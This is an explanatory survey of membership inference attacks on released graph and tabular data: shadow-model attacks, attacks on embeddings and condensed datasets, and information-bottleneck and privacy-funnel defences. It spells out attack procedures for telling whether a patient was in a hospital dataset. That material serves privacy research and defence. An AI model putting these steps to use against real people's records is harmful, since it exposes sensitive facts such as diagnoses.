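# Information-bottleneck feature extraction as a defence against membership inference on shared graph and tabular data

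## What does it mean for shared data to leak membership?

Information-bottleneck feature extraction prepares data for sharing. The data holder passes every record through an encoder, a trained function that keeps the information useful for predicting some label and discards as much of the rest as possible. Outsiders receive the encoder's output instead of the original records. Researchers have proposed the technique as a defence against membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the data used to build a model or a release. Records in that data are called members, and all others are called non-members.

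The standard example is a group of hospitals that want to learn from their combined data without sharing patient records. In *Federated Graph Condensation with Information Bottleneck Principles*, Yan, He and colleagues (2024) describe a healthcare system in which each hospital holds data on some of the patients, including their attributes and interactions. Their system, FedGC, lets the hospitals jointly release a small synthetic graph. If every patient in the original graph had the same disease, membership alone would reveal a person's diagnosis. Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of a researcher who takes a list of people infected with COVID-19, adds the known friendships among them, and trains a model on the resulting network. Even if the model uses no information about the disease, anyone who can establish that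 a person was in the network learns that the person was infected.

The same thing happens with tables. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Membership in its training data means that a person has cancer. They add that membership may reveal nothing of interest if a model was trained on the general population. Outside medicine, *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes a firm that queries a competitor's model to find out which of its own customers the competitor also serves.

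In all these cases the attacker already holds all or much of the target's record and wants one more fact. Sceptics think this fact is seldom worth much. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues that if a dataset covers only part of a population, a target can always reply that the matching record belongs to somebody else (plausible deniability), and if it covers everybody, membership is no secret. This is a good argument for a general table with a few coarse columns. It is weaker for a disease cohort with detailed records, because every member shares the sensitive fact and few strangers will match on hundreds of attributes. The paper itself lists such cohorts among the cases in which membership can do harm, and notes that the American standards institute NIST and the British data regulator ICO both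 treat the attack as a possible breach of confidentiality.

### Rows, nodes and neighbours

A table row is the simpler kind of record. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) uses Texas hospital data in which each row is one hospital stay. Each row has 6,170 yes-or-no features covering the cause of injury, the diagnosis, the procedures, and general details such as age and length of stay. The task is to predict the patient's main procedure, which is one of the 100 most frequent. Once trained on such a table, an ordinary model bases its prediction for a patient on that patient's row alone.

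A node in a graph has features, links to other nodes, and sometimes a label. Cora, a common benchmark in this literature, contains 2,708 scientific documents joined by 5,429 citations. Each document has 1,433 features recording which words occur in it, and belongs to one of seven classes. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on the features of all the documents but only 20 labels per class, which covers about 5% of the documents. Labels are normally this scarce in graphs.

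Their model is the most common graph neural network (GNN), a model that classifies a node from its own features and those of its neighbours. Each layer does two things to node *i*:

$$z_i=\sum_{j\in N(i)\cup\{i\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\,x_j,\qquad x_i'=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_iW)$$

The first formula adds up the features *x* of the node and its neighbours *N(i)*, weighting each according to the number of links *d* at both ends, with every node counted as linked to itself. If a patient has two neighbours, and each of those also has two, all the weights equal one third and the sum is the average of the three people's features. The second formula multiplies the sum by a learned weight matrix *W* and sets negative values to zero. A second layer brings in the neighbours' neighbours. A softmax then turns the result into one probability per class.

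In a patient network, one patient's data affect the predictions for other people, and membership can mean several things. *A Survey on Privacy in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes attacks on a node, on a link and on a whole graph. For a patient network the question is usually about the node, but definitions of a member node vary. Olatunji and colleagues count every node of the training graph as a member. *A Unified Framework of Graph Information Bottleneck for Robustness and Membership Privacy* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2023) treats the few labelled nodes on which the model trained as members and the unlabelled rest as non-members. A defence that makes labelled and unlabelled nodes harder to tell apart therefore does not necessarily hide who was in the graph.

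### What the data holder hands over

A release is whatever the data holder gives to others, and an attacker's options depend on its form.

When the hospital shares **transformed features**, it replaces each patient's row with a new row of numbers, and in a graph it may leave the links unchanged. An attacker who holds someone's raw record must transform it in the same way before comparing it with the shared data, either by obtaining the encoder or by imitating it.

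A **condensed dataset** is a small synthetic table or graph, built so that models trained on it perform like models trained on the original. Its rows do not correspond to individual people, so nobody can look for a patient in it directly. It may still contain information about the patients, because it was fitted to their data.

Most research on membership inference assumes that the release is a **trained model**. The recipient may get the model's weights, or only black-box access, meaning an interface that accepts a record and returns class probabilities.

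### The shadow-model attack

An attacker with black-box access wants to know how the target model's answers on members differ from its answers on non-members, but does not know who the members are. Shokri and colleagues solved this by having the attacker build a shadow model, an imitation of the target whose members the attacker does know. For a hospital table, the attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker obtains records that resemble the hospital's, for instance from another hospital in the same region.
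2. The attacker splits them in two and trains a shadow model on one part, for the same task as the target model.
3. The attacker runs both parts through the shadow model and writes down the output probabilities for every record, marking those from the training part "in" and the others "out".
4. On these marked outputs the attacker trains a second, smaller model, the attack classifier, to tell "in" from "out".
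5. The attacker submits the real patient's record to the target model and passes the resulting probabilities to the attack classifier, which returns a membership score.

Dai and colleagues write step 4 for graphs as a minimisation over the parameters of the attack classifier $f_A$:

$$\min\; -\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{in}}\log f_A(\hat y_i)\;-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{out}}\log\bigl(1-f_A(\hat y_i)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the shadow model's vector of probabilities for node *i*. The loss is small when the classifier gives scores near 1 to members and near 0 to non-members. On a graph, the attacker in step 5 submits the node and whatever neighbours the attacker knows. Olatunji and colleagues stress that these may differ from the node's neighbours in the training graph.

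When the release is a condensed graph, no target model exists yet. In the attack that Yan and colleagues consider, the attacker trains one on the released graph and then runs membership inference against it.

The attack can work even when the attacker lacks closely similar data. Shokri and colleagues attacked a model that Google's prediction service had trained on shopping records, and reached a precision of 0.935 using real data for the shadow models. Precision is the share of records flagged as members that really are members, and guessing would have given 0.5. Precision was still 0.795 with synthetic records generated only from the overall frequency of each feature. For graphs, *Node-Level Membership Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the attack still works when the shadow data come from a different distribution or the shadow model has a different architecture.

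Membership usually leaks because of overfitting. A model that has partly memorised its training records is more accurate and more confident on them than on new ones. Shokri and colleagues found this pattern in models trained by Google's service.

| Dataset (classes) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census (2) | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 |
| Purchases (2) | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 |
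| Purchases (20) | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.590 |
| Texas hospital stays (100) | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.657 |
| Locations (30) | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.678 |
| Purchases (50) | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.860 |
| Purchases (100) | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 |

When the gap between training and test accuracy is close to zero, the attack does no better than chance. But the size of the gap does not fully predict how well the attack works. The location model and the 50-class purchase model have almost the same gap, yet the attack is far more precise against the purchase model. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) concludes that overfitting is sufficient for membership to leak, which does not rule out other causes. For GNNs, Olatunji and colleagues found that models which generalise well can still be exposed, and they attribute this mostly to the graph structure that the model learns.

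The type of model also matters. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models on random halves of the patients in a table of emergency-department records, then tested for each training record whether including its patient had shifted the model's predictions. They detected a shift for 93.5% of the training records with random forests, 3.6% with a neural network for tables and 0.8% with logistic regression, although they had tuned every model to do well on new patients. Detecting a shift across 200 models does not amount to a successful attack on one of them, but such attacks rely on these shifts, and the share of records with a detectable shift varied about a hundredfold with the choice of model.

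### Averages and exposed individuals

An attack gives each record a score, and the attacker flags records above a chosen threshold as members. The true-positive rate is the share of members flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. The attack AUC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It is the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

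An attack can completely breach a few people's privacy without this showing in its AUC. In a test on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, suppose a selective attack recognises 20 members with certainty, ranks them above everybody else, and orders the remaining 1,980 people at random. Its AUC is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. A diffuse attack can reach the same AUC by giving all members very slightly higher scores on average. At a threshold that flags one non-member in a thousand, the selective attack flags its 20 members and about one more by chance, a true-positive rate of 2.1%. The diffuse attack flags about one member, or 0.1%, if its scores are normally distributed.

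Average accuracy can also overstate leakage. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested a simple attack that flags records on which the model's loss is low. The attack was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members. It was good at recognising non-members, whose losses were sometimes very high, but could not identify members with confidence. The paper therefore recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. This practice has since spread; *LeakBoost* (2026), for example, reports that figure first and AUC only as a supplement.

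How much a flag is worth also depends on how rare members are. Jebreel and colleagues use a weighted precision, where *p* is the proportion of members among the people the attacker might test:

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{p\times \text{TPR}}{p\times \text{TPR}+(1-p)\times \text{FPR}}$$

At their suggested *p* of 10%, the selective attack in the example has a precision of 70%, below the 95% at which they consider deniability lost. But if the attacker raises the threshold slightly, the false alarms disappear and the 20 certain members remain. Low precision at one threshold is therefore poor evidence that everyone is safe.

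Even the stricter measure is an average over people. Knolle and colleagues audited medical models with likelihood-ratio attacks, which are more powerful than the shadow-model attack described above. They computed a separate AUC for each patient by comparing models trained with and without that patient's data. In every dataset, including a table of health records, they found a few patients for whom the attack was highly effective, even though the overall AUC was close to guessing. Overall results at false-positive rates as low as one in 10,000 did not reveal these patients either. A published AUC near 50% therefore rules out a leak that affects most members, but a few members may still be highly exposed.

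### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

A defence that claims to remove information needs a way to measure it. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is:

$$H(A)=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. If a person is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, membership has an entropy of 1 bit. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. Entropy can also measure a model's confidence, as in Shokri and colleagues' work. A prediction of 90% against 10% has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while one of 60% against 40% has 0.97 bits. Members tend to receive more confident, lower-entropy predictions.

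Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B)=H(A)-H(A\mid B)$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about *A* that remains once *B* is known. Mutual information is zero when *A* and *B* are independent. The goal of the information bottleneck is to extract features that have high mutual information with the label and low mutual information with the original record.

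Mutual information is also an average, so it can be very small even when a few people are completely exposed. In the example of the selective attack, let *A* be membership and let *B* be whether the attack recognises the person with certainty. Before the attack, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each person's membership. Recognition removes all of it, but only for 20 of the 2,000 people, so the mutual information is about 0.01 bits.

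The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution *p* lies from another, *q*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are identical. It is 0.33 bits from the confident prediction above (90/10) to the hesitant one (60/40) and 0.45 bits in the opposite direction, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The mutual information between *A* and *B* is a special case, the KL divergence between how they occur together and how they would occur together if they were independent. A designer can therefore replace a mutual information that nobody can compute with a computable divergence.

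### Why defences inside a model do not protect released data

Most defences against membership inference protect a model. Some change its outputs, for example by rounding the probabilities, returning only the most likely class, or adding noise. Others change its training through regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting individual records too closely. One common form, L2 regularisation, penalises large weights.

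Shokri and colleagues tried several of these defences on a neural network trained on the Texas hospital table. Without any defence, the attack classified 83% of records correctly. It still reached 73% when the model returned only the most likely class, because the model made different mistakes on members and non-members. Moderate L2 regularisation lowered the attack to 66% without hurting the model's own accuracy. Stronger regularisation lowered it to 52%, close to guessing, but the model's accuracy fell from 55% to 35%. For GNNs, Olatunji and colleagues proposed adding noise to the outputs or altering the neighbourhood that accompanies a query, and reported large reductions in the attack with negligible loss of performance. Dai and colleagues dispute the last part, arguing that such noise sacrifices much of the classification performance.

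These defences work only while the data holder controls the model. A hospital that releases features or a condensed graph gives up that control. The recipient can choose the architecture, turn off regularisation, train for as long as they like, and read the probabilities without rounding or added noise. A recipient of a table can pick a random forest, the model type that retained the most in the emergency-department experiment. Yan and colleagues note that traditional model-based defences no longer apply to condensed graphs, because an attacker can train any model on them. Differential privacy, a formal limit on the influence of any one record, also doesn't protect the shared data if the hospital applies it only to training its own model and then releases the data separately.

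A recipient cannot extract more information about membership from a release than the release contains, whatever computation they run on it. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. If the hospital removes the traces of its patients before sharing the data, no model or attack can recover them from the release. A defence for shared data therefore has to change the data themselves.

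## How much membership information leaks from shared embeddings and condensed datasets?

An embedding replaces a record with a short list of numbers, and a condensed dataset replaces thousands of records with a few dozen artificial ones. Both discard most of the original data, but in experiments this was only sometimes enough to hide membership without a further defence. Embeddings leaked membership information in the earliest tests. Condensed datasets leaked almost nothing measurable on large image collections but a great deal on small graphs.

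### Embeddings of nodes and whole graphs

A GNN's inner layers turn each node into a vector, and data holders sometimes publish these vectors so that others can analyse the graph with less computation. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* (Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar, 2020) was the first study to measure what such vectors reveal about membership. It trained each GNN on part of one of three citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed), so the model never saw that network's remaining nodes.

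The attacker sees the embeddings but no predictions. The attacker trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each embedding into a single number and tries to rebuild the embedding from it. A clustering algorithm then splits the nodes into two groups by that number. The attacker needs a few nodes whose membership is known to tell which group contains the members. The attack works because training fits the GNN to the nodes it was trained on, so their embeddings end up in somewhat different places from those of new nodes.

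For comparison, Duddu and colleagues also attacked a GNN's predictions in two ways. A confidence attack flags a node as a training member if its highest class probability exceeds a threshold, and needs no similar data. A shadow-model attack needs a similar graph and knowledge of the target's architecture. The table gives each attack's accuracy, with ranges covering four GNN architectures. Guessing would score 50%.

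| Dataset | Embeddings | Predictions, confidence attack | Predictions, shadow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 54–57% | 78% | 62% |
| Citeseer | 57–67% | 64% | 61% |
| Pubmed | 70–86% | 61% | 56% |

On Pubmed, the embeddings leaked far more membership information than the predictions did, but on Cora they leaked far less. A data holder therefore cannot judge the risk of releasing embeddings by testing an attack on the finished classifier. When the researchers increased one type of GNN from two layers to six, so that each node's vector averaged over more neighbours, the accuracy of the confidence attack fell by 8%, and the model's accuracy on new nodes also fell.

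In the experiment, the attacker already has a node's embedding and must judge whether the GNN was trained on that node. Someone attacking a hospital's release faces a different problem. If the hospital publishes embeddings of only its own patients, everyone in the release is a patient, and the attacker must work out whether any row belongs to the target. Links reconstructed from the embeddings might help. In a separate attack, Duddu and colleagues used a similar graph to learn to reconstruct links, and correctly judged whether two nodes were connected 91% of the time on Cora and 93% on Citeseer, but only 57% on Pubmed. An attacker who knows a patient's contacts could look for a row with the same pattern of connections.

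A GNN can also compress an entire graph into one vector. In *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that data owners tend to regard such a vector as sanitised, and they test whether it is. Their attacker has the 192-number vector and a smaller graph, and tries to determine whether the original graph contains the smaller one. A drug company's rival could use this attack to check whether a secret molecule contains a certain structure.

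The attacker also has other graphs of the same kind and trains an attack model on them. This model turns the smaller graph into a vector, takes the difference between that vector and the shared embedding, and predicts whether the smaller graph is part of the larger one. On DD, a collection of protein graphs, the attack reached an AUC of 98% when the smaller graph contained 80% of the protein's nodes, or about 227 on average. When it contained only 20%, the AUC was still 82%. The ENZYMES graphs have 33 nodes on average, so a 20% sample is six or seven nodes, and the best AUC for samples of this size was 86%. The attack was weaker on NCI1, a collection of molecules, where it reached 70% for the large samples and 64% for the small ones with a more elaborate way of combining the node vectors. On DD and ENZYMES, the AUC was at least 77% even when the attacker assumed the wrong architecture for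 the embedding model.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on graphs that the embedding model had not trained on. The information therefore came from the vector itself, not from memorisation by the model, so preventing overfitting would not have removed it. The equivalent attack on a patient network would find a group of patients with known contacts. Neither this study nor the one on node embeddings shows how confidently an attacker could identify a single person, because both report only average accuracy or AUC.

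### The claim that condensation protects members

Condensation goes further than embedding because no released row corresponds to a real record. In *Privacy for Free*, Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) argued that this protects members without additional measures. The paper won an outstanding paper award at the machine-learning conference ICML, and later work on graphs relies on it.

Their analysis concerns distribution matching, a method that adjusts the synthetic records until their average features equal those of the originals. In the simplest case, where the features are linear functions of the record, the result is

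$$s_i^{*}=s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_j$$

The *x* are the *n* original records, and the *s* are the starting values of the *m* synthetic ones. The formula moves all synthetic records by the same amount, so that their average matches the average of the originals. Each original record has a weight of 1/*n* in that average. If 1,000 patients have an average blood pressure of 120, removing one whose blood pressure is 180 lowers the average by 0.06. Dong and colleagues concluded that removing one record changes the distribution of models trained on the synthetic data by a KL divergence on the order of *m*/*n*, which is small when a few synthetic records replace many originals.

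The formula also shows why the starting values matter. If the data holder starts from random noise, the original records affect the synthetic ones only through their average, whereas starting from real records makes each synthetic record a real one plus a small shift.

The experiments confirmed this on three image collections, each condensed to a synthetic set with 1% as many images as the original. The attacker could see the synthetic images and the model trained on them, and knew the distribution of the originals. The attack flagged images as members when the model's loss on them was low. The table shows the attack's advantage, which is twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds 50%, so guessing scores 0% and a perfect attack scores 100%.

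| Training data | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, chosen at random | 21.0% | 92.8% | 84.0% |
| Synthetic images that started as real ones | 83.7% | 64.2% | 47.0% |
| Synthetic images that started as noise | −0.3% | 1.1% | −0.6% |

A stronger likelihood-ratio attack, which used 256 shadow models, also did no better than guessing against the images that started as noise (AUC around 50%).

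### The rebuttal

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, pointed out that these figures come from two different tests. Dong and colleagues measured the attack on members in general for the synthetic images that started as noise, but for the real images they measured it only on the 1% they had picked for training and an equal number they had not.

Keeping a random 1% of the images is a crude way to condense a dataset. When Carlini and colleagues tested this on all of CIFAR-10, as condensation from noise had been tested, the attack's advantage dropped from 92.8% to 1.6%. The advantage against condensation from noise was 1.06% (±1.20 percentage points), so the experiment gives no evidence that it protects members better than a random sample does.

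A random sample is not private. If a hospital publishes the raw records of 20 of its 1,000 patients, an attacker who has to classify all 1,000 patients and 1,000 strangers can label those 20 as members and everyone else as non-members. As with the selective attack described earlier, the attacker's average advantage is small, just 2%, even though 20 people are completely exposed.

The corrected figure does not prove that condensation from noise exposes anyone in this way. To find out whether it can, Carlini and colleagues built two versions of CIFAR-10 that differed in one image. The first kept only one image from one class, and the second kept two from that class. They condensed both versions many times and trained classifiers on the results. An attacker correctly identified which version every classifier came from.

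This result fits the formula because distribution matching handles each class separately, so *n* is the number of records in the class, not the whole dataset. A record's weight of 1/*n* is 1/5,000 in a class of 5,000 and 1/2 in a class of two.

Carlini and colleagues also rejected Dong and colleagues' theory. In the linear case, the method only shifts the average of random noise, which cannot noticeably improve a classifier, so the proof covers a procedure of no practical use. The proof also assumes that training picks a model at random according to a particular formula. With a bounded loss, that assumption alone implies differential privacy, whatever the condensation does. Dong and colleagues had argued that their results extend to non-linear features, and had checked by experiment that the averages still match, but the proof still depends on the assumption about training.

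Condensation also reduced accuracy. Models trained on the condensed CIFAR-10 images classified 59% of new images correctly, while the best models trained on all the data exceed 96%. Earlier researchers had reached 64% and 66% with differentially private training, which adds noise to every update of the model and provides a formal privacy guarantee. Carlini and colleagues trained such a model with the same architecture used in the condensation work and got 61%, with an attack advantage of 2.8%. That is higher than the 1.06% for condensation, although the margins of error overlap. The comparison is decisive for someone who only needs a classifier, but less so for a hospital that wants to share data, because differentially private training produces a model and not a dataset.

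### Leakage from condensed graphs

The results for images look reassuring on average, but those for graphs do not. Yan and colleagues first built their system without an information bottleneck. It jointly condenses several hospitals' graphs by adjusting a synthetic graph until a model trained on it would receive the same updates as from the real graphs. In tests on Cora and Citeseer, they ran membership inference attacks on the synthetic graph repeatedly as it was being built, and found that the attack's AUC rose together with the accuracy of models trained on the graph. This is expected, because the synthetic features are useless and reveal nothing while they are random, and they become useful by fitting the members' data.

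The table gives the accuracy and attack AUC for the finished graphs, still without the bottleneck. Training nodes are the labelled nodes that the system fits the synthetic graph to.

| Dataset | Training nodes | Model accuracy | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 120 | 71.3% | 87.2% |
| Cora | 140 | 79.4% | 76.4% |
| Flickr | 44,625 | 54.0% | 62.1% |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 90,941 | 73.2% | 64.0% |
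| Reddit | 153,932 | 93.1% | 61.1% |

The two smallest graphs leak the most because their condensed versions are large relative to their training sets. Cora's condensed graph has about 70 nodes and its training set has 140, so the release contains one synthetic node for every two training nodes. The usual compression figure of 2.6% obscures this because it is a share of all 2,708 nodes in the original graph. In ogbn-arxiv, a much larger citation network, there is one synthetic node for every 215 training nodes. Across datasets, a more useful release did not necessarily leak more. The Reddit graph produced the most accurate models and had the lowest AUC.

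Even the large graphs leaked more than the condensed images. Dong and colleagues had also tried a method on images that matches updates instead of averages, and found an advantage close to zero, so the technique alone does not explain the difference. A data holder cannot assume that the results for images carry over to graphs.

Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Random Walk Guided Hyperbolic Graph Distillation*, help to put such figures in context by comparing them with attacks on models trained on the whole graph and on a random selection of real nodes. They also attacked models trained on graphs from several condensation methods, including their own, HyDRO, which uses a curved geometry suited to tree-like networks and tries to preserve how quickly a random walk spreads through the graph. Some of the results follow, given as attack accuracy instead of AUC.

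| Release | Citeseer: model accuracy | Citeseer: attack accuracy | Pubmed: model accuracy | Pubmed: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 71.8% | 81.7% | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| Random real nodes | 63.8% | 69.1% | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| GCond | 73.1% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 72.5% |
| GEOM | 64.9% | 84.7% | 78.3% | 78.8% |
| GDEM | 72.5% | 70.1% | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| HyDRO | 72.8% | 72.3% | 78.2% | 71.0% |

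Most condensation methods leaked less than the whole graph, so shrinking the data did help. HyDRO, whose protection Long and colleagues describe as robust, combined high model accuracy with less leakage than most of its competitors. But the attack still classified 72% of nodes correctly on Citeseer, slightly more than when the release consisted of random real nodes. None of the eight graph distillation methods they tested on Citeseer leaked less than the random selection, and GEOM leaked more than the whole graph. On Pubmed, only GDEM was clearly better than the random selection. On Flickr, attack accuracy was between 53% and 56% for every release, including the whole graph, so condensation had little leakage to remove and a low figure is not evidence that a method protects privacy.

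### What shrinking a dataset hides

Condensation from noise hides individual records. It can also hide membership if enough people contribute to each part of the release that no one person makes a visible difference. The size of the release is a poor guide to whether they do. A hospital with 50,000 patients might publish only 500 synthetic ones, but if it condenses each diagnosis separately and only two patients have a certain rare disease, the synthetic patients with that disease depend on those two people, whose membership may be especially sensitive.

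Some systems nevertheless rely on condensation itself for protection. *Rethinking Federated Graph Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes FedGM, in which each hospital condenses its own patient graph and sends the result to a central server. The server joins the condensed graphs, improves them, and trains a model for all the hospitals. The paper describes condensed graphs as preserving privacy and cites Dong and colleagues for the claim that condensation by matching updates can protect it. However, Dong and colleagues' proof covers only the matching of averages, and they left other methods to future work. The FedGM paper does not mention the rebuttal, and its experiments measure accuracy but include no membership attacks.

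It also argues that privacy risk is low because each hospital transmits its condensed data only once. That happens in the first stage, but in the second stage the hospitals repeatedly compute model updates from their real graphs, separately for each class, and send them to the server. The second stage raised average accuracy from 72.9% to 74.6%, so a hospital could skip it with a modest loss of accuracy.

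The paper observes that a class with many nodes at one participant often has few at another, and treats this imbalance as a threat to accuracy. In the first stage, the imbalance also threatens privacy, because a hospital with only a handful of patients in some class fits its synthetic nodes for that class to those few people. The server receives these nodes before combining them with anyone else's data.

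## What does the information-bottleneck objective ask of the shared features?

The information bottleneck reduces what each record in a release contains, unlike condensation, which reduces the number of records. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) introduced it as a theory of data compression. One of the paper's examples is speech, where a transcript takes up far less space than a recording but preserves all the words.

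### The objective

Let *X* be the original record, *Y* its label and *Z* the features that the encoder produces. The encoder may be random, so the same record can produce different features on different occasions. The objective is

$$\min_{p(z\mid x)}\;-I(Z;Y)+\gamma\,I(Z;X)$$

The first term of the objective rewards information about the label, and the second penalises information about the record, weighted by the compression weight γ. If γ is 0.1, revealing another bit about the record improves the objective only if it adds more than 0.1 bits about the label.

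The meaning of β varies between papers. Tishby and colleagues minimise I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y), where β weights the utility term, so their β equals 1/γ and a large value means little compression. Dai and colleagues use β for the γ used here, so a large β means strong compression.

Because the encoder computes *Z* from *X* alone, the data-processing inequality imposes two limits:

$$I(Z;Y)\le I(X;Y),\qquad I(Z;Y)\le I(Z;X)$$

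The features cannot contain more information about the label than the record does, or more about the label than they do about the record. They are sufficient if they contain as much information about the label as the record does. Sufficient features are also minimal if no other sufficient features contain less information about the record. Suppose a hospital wants to predict readmission and knows each patient's exact probability of returning. That probability is sufficient and minimal, because it preserves everything the record implies about readmission and nothing else.

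At γ = 0 the objective gives no reason to discard anything, and the raw record is as good a release as any. With a small positive γ, the encoder first drops information irrelevant to the label, because this doesn't reduce utility. As γ rises, it also drops information about the label. Once γ reaches 1, an empty release is optimal, as Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026) show in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*. Each bit about the record yields at most one bit about the label, so the penalty for sharing a feature is then at least as large as the gain in utility.

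Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best encoder. In the notation used here, it is

$$p(z\mid x)\;\propto\;p(z)\,\exp\!\Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid z)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The encoder tends to assign each record a feature value that implies nearly the same label probabilities as the record does. Two patients with the same risk of readmission therefore receive features from the same distribution, however much their records differ otherwise. When γ is small, each record almost always gets the value with the closest prediction. When γ is large, the assignment becomes more random. The formula is circular, since p(y|z) depends on the encoder, so Tishby and colleagues start from a guess and recalculate repeatedly. They also assume that the true joint distribution of records and labels is available, but a hospital has only a sample from it.

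### A three-bit example

Suppose a record consists of three independent fair bits, and the label is the first bit, flipped 10% of the time. The label has 1 bit of entropy, of which 0.469 bits remain once the first bit is known, so the record contains 0.531 bits of information about the label. The table compares four releases, and a lower score is better.

| Release | I(Z;X) | I(Z;Y) | Score at γ = 0.1 | Score at γ = 0.5 | Score at γ = 1 |
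|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three bits | 3 | 0.531 | −0.231 | 0.969 | 2.469 |
| First bit | 1 | 0.531 | −0.431 | −0.031 | 0.469 |
| First bit, flipped 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0.320 | −0.267 | −0.054 | 0.211 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the second and third bits removes two bits of information about the record and none about the label, so the recipient can still predict the label correctly 90% of the time. Flipping the first bit removes another 0.469 bits about the record, but it also removes 0.211 bits about the label and lowers the recipient's accuracy to 82%. Flipping it is worthwhile only if γ exceeds 0.45.

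If the data holder can choose any flip rate, the best rate is about 0.1% at γ = 0.25, 1% at γ = 0.37 and 10% at γ = 0.55. From γ = 0.64 upwards, the best choice is to release nothing. Exact sufficiency is therefore optimal only in the limit as γ approaches zero, although the loss from using it is negligible when γ is small. The release falls from 95% of the available label information at γ = 0.37 to none at γ = 0.64, well before γ = 1.

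Tishby and colleagues also describe compression by the average number of records that share a feature value, which is 2 to the power H(X|Z). In the example, which has eight possible records, releasing all three bits identifies the record exactly, while releasing only the first bit leaves four possibilities. This ambiguity protects the record's contents, but a membership attacker usually knows them already.

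### Information that the label does not cover

The label determines what counts as relevant. In Tishby and colleagues' speech example, the label could be the transcript or the speaker's identity, depending on the task. If it is the transcript, the objective does not reward the encoder for preserving the speaker's voice.

This is a serious drawback when the purpose of sharing is open-ended. Suppose the second bit in the example records whether a patient smokes, and a researcher later wants to study a disease that depends only on smoking. The first bit alone is sufficient for the original task but contains no information about the new one, and no later analysis can recover what the encoder discarded. The data holder could include several labels in *Y* from the start, but the features would then have to reveal more about each record, and the labels would still not cover questions that nobody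 foresaw.

### Naming a secret instead

The bottleneck objective penalises sensitive and harmless information equally. A bit about a patient's HIV status carries the same penalty as a bit about their shoe size, and if HIV status predicts the label, the encoder keeps it. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) accordingly describes I(Z;X) as a measure of complexity rather than harm.

In *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) let the data holder name a private variable *S*, such as a diagnosis. Their privacy funnel suppresses *S* while preserving at least *R* bits about the record:

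$$\min_{p(z\mid x)}\;I(Z;S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(Z;X)\ge R$$

They call the funnel the opposite of the bottleneck, which preserves information about a named variable and minimises information about the record. In the three-bit example, suppose the first bit is private and *R* is 2. The funnel releases the second and third bits, which contain no information about the first and don't help predict the label. The bottleneck, at a low γ, releases the first bit almost unaltered. If the second bit is private instead, the bottleneck hides it completely, but only because it is irrelevant to the label.

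Makhdoumi and colleagues compute a release by starting with the original data and repeatedly merging two values into one, for example two age groups. At each step they choose the merger that reduces leakage about *S* the most while preserving *R* bits, which does not guarantee the best result overall.

They also justify mutual information as a measure of privacy. If an attacker's loss from guessing *S* wrongly is at most *L*, seeing the release *Z* lowers their average loss by no more than 2√2 · *L* · √I(Z;S), with information measured in nats. Because of the square root, the guarantee is strong only when leakage is very small. For a loss between 0 and 1, I(Z;S) must be at most about 0.0000125 nats for the bound to guarantee an improvement of no more than 0.01.

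Zhong and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their features must preserve as much information about the label as possible, stay within a limit on information about the record, and be exactly independent of the private variable:

$$\max_{p(z\mid x)}\;I(Z;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(Z;X)\le R,\quad I(Z;S)=0$$

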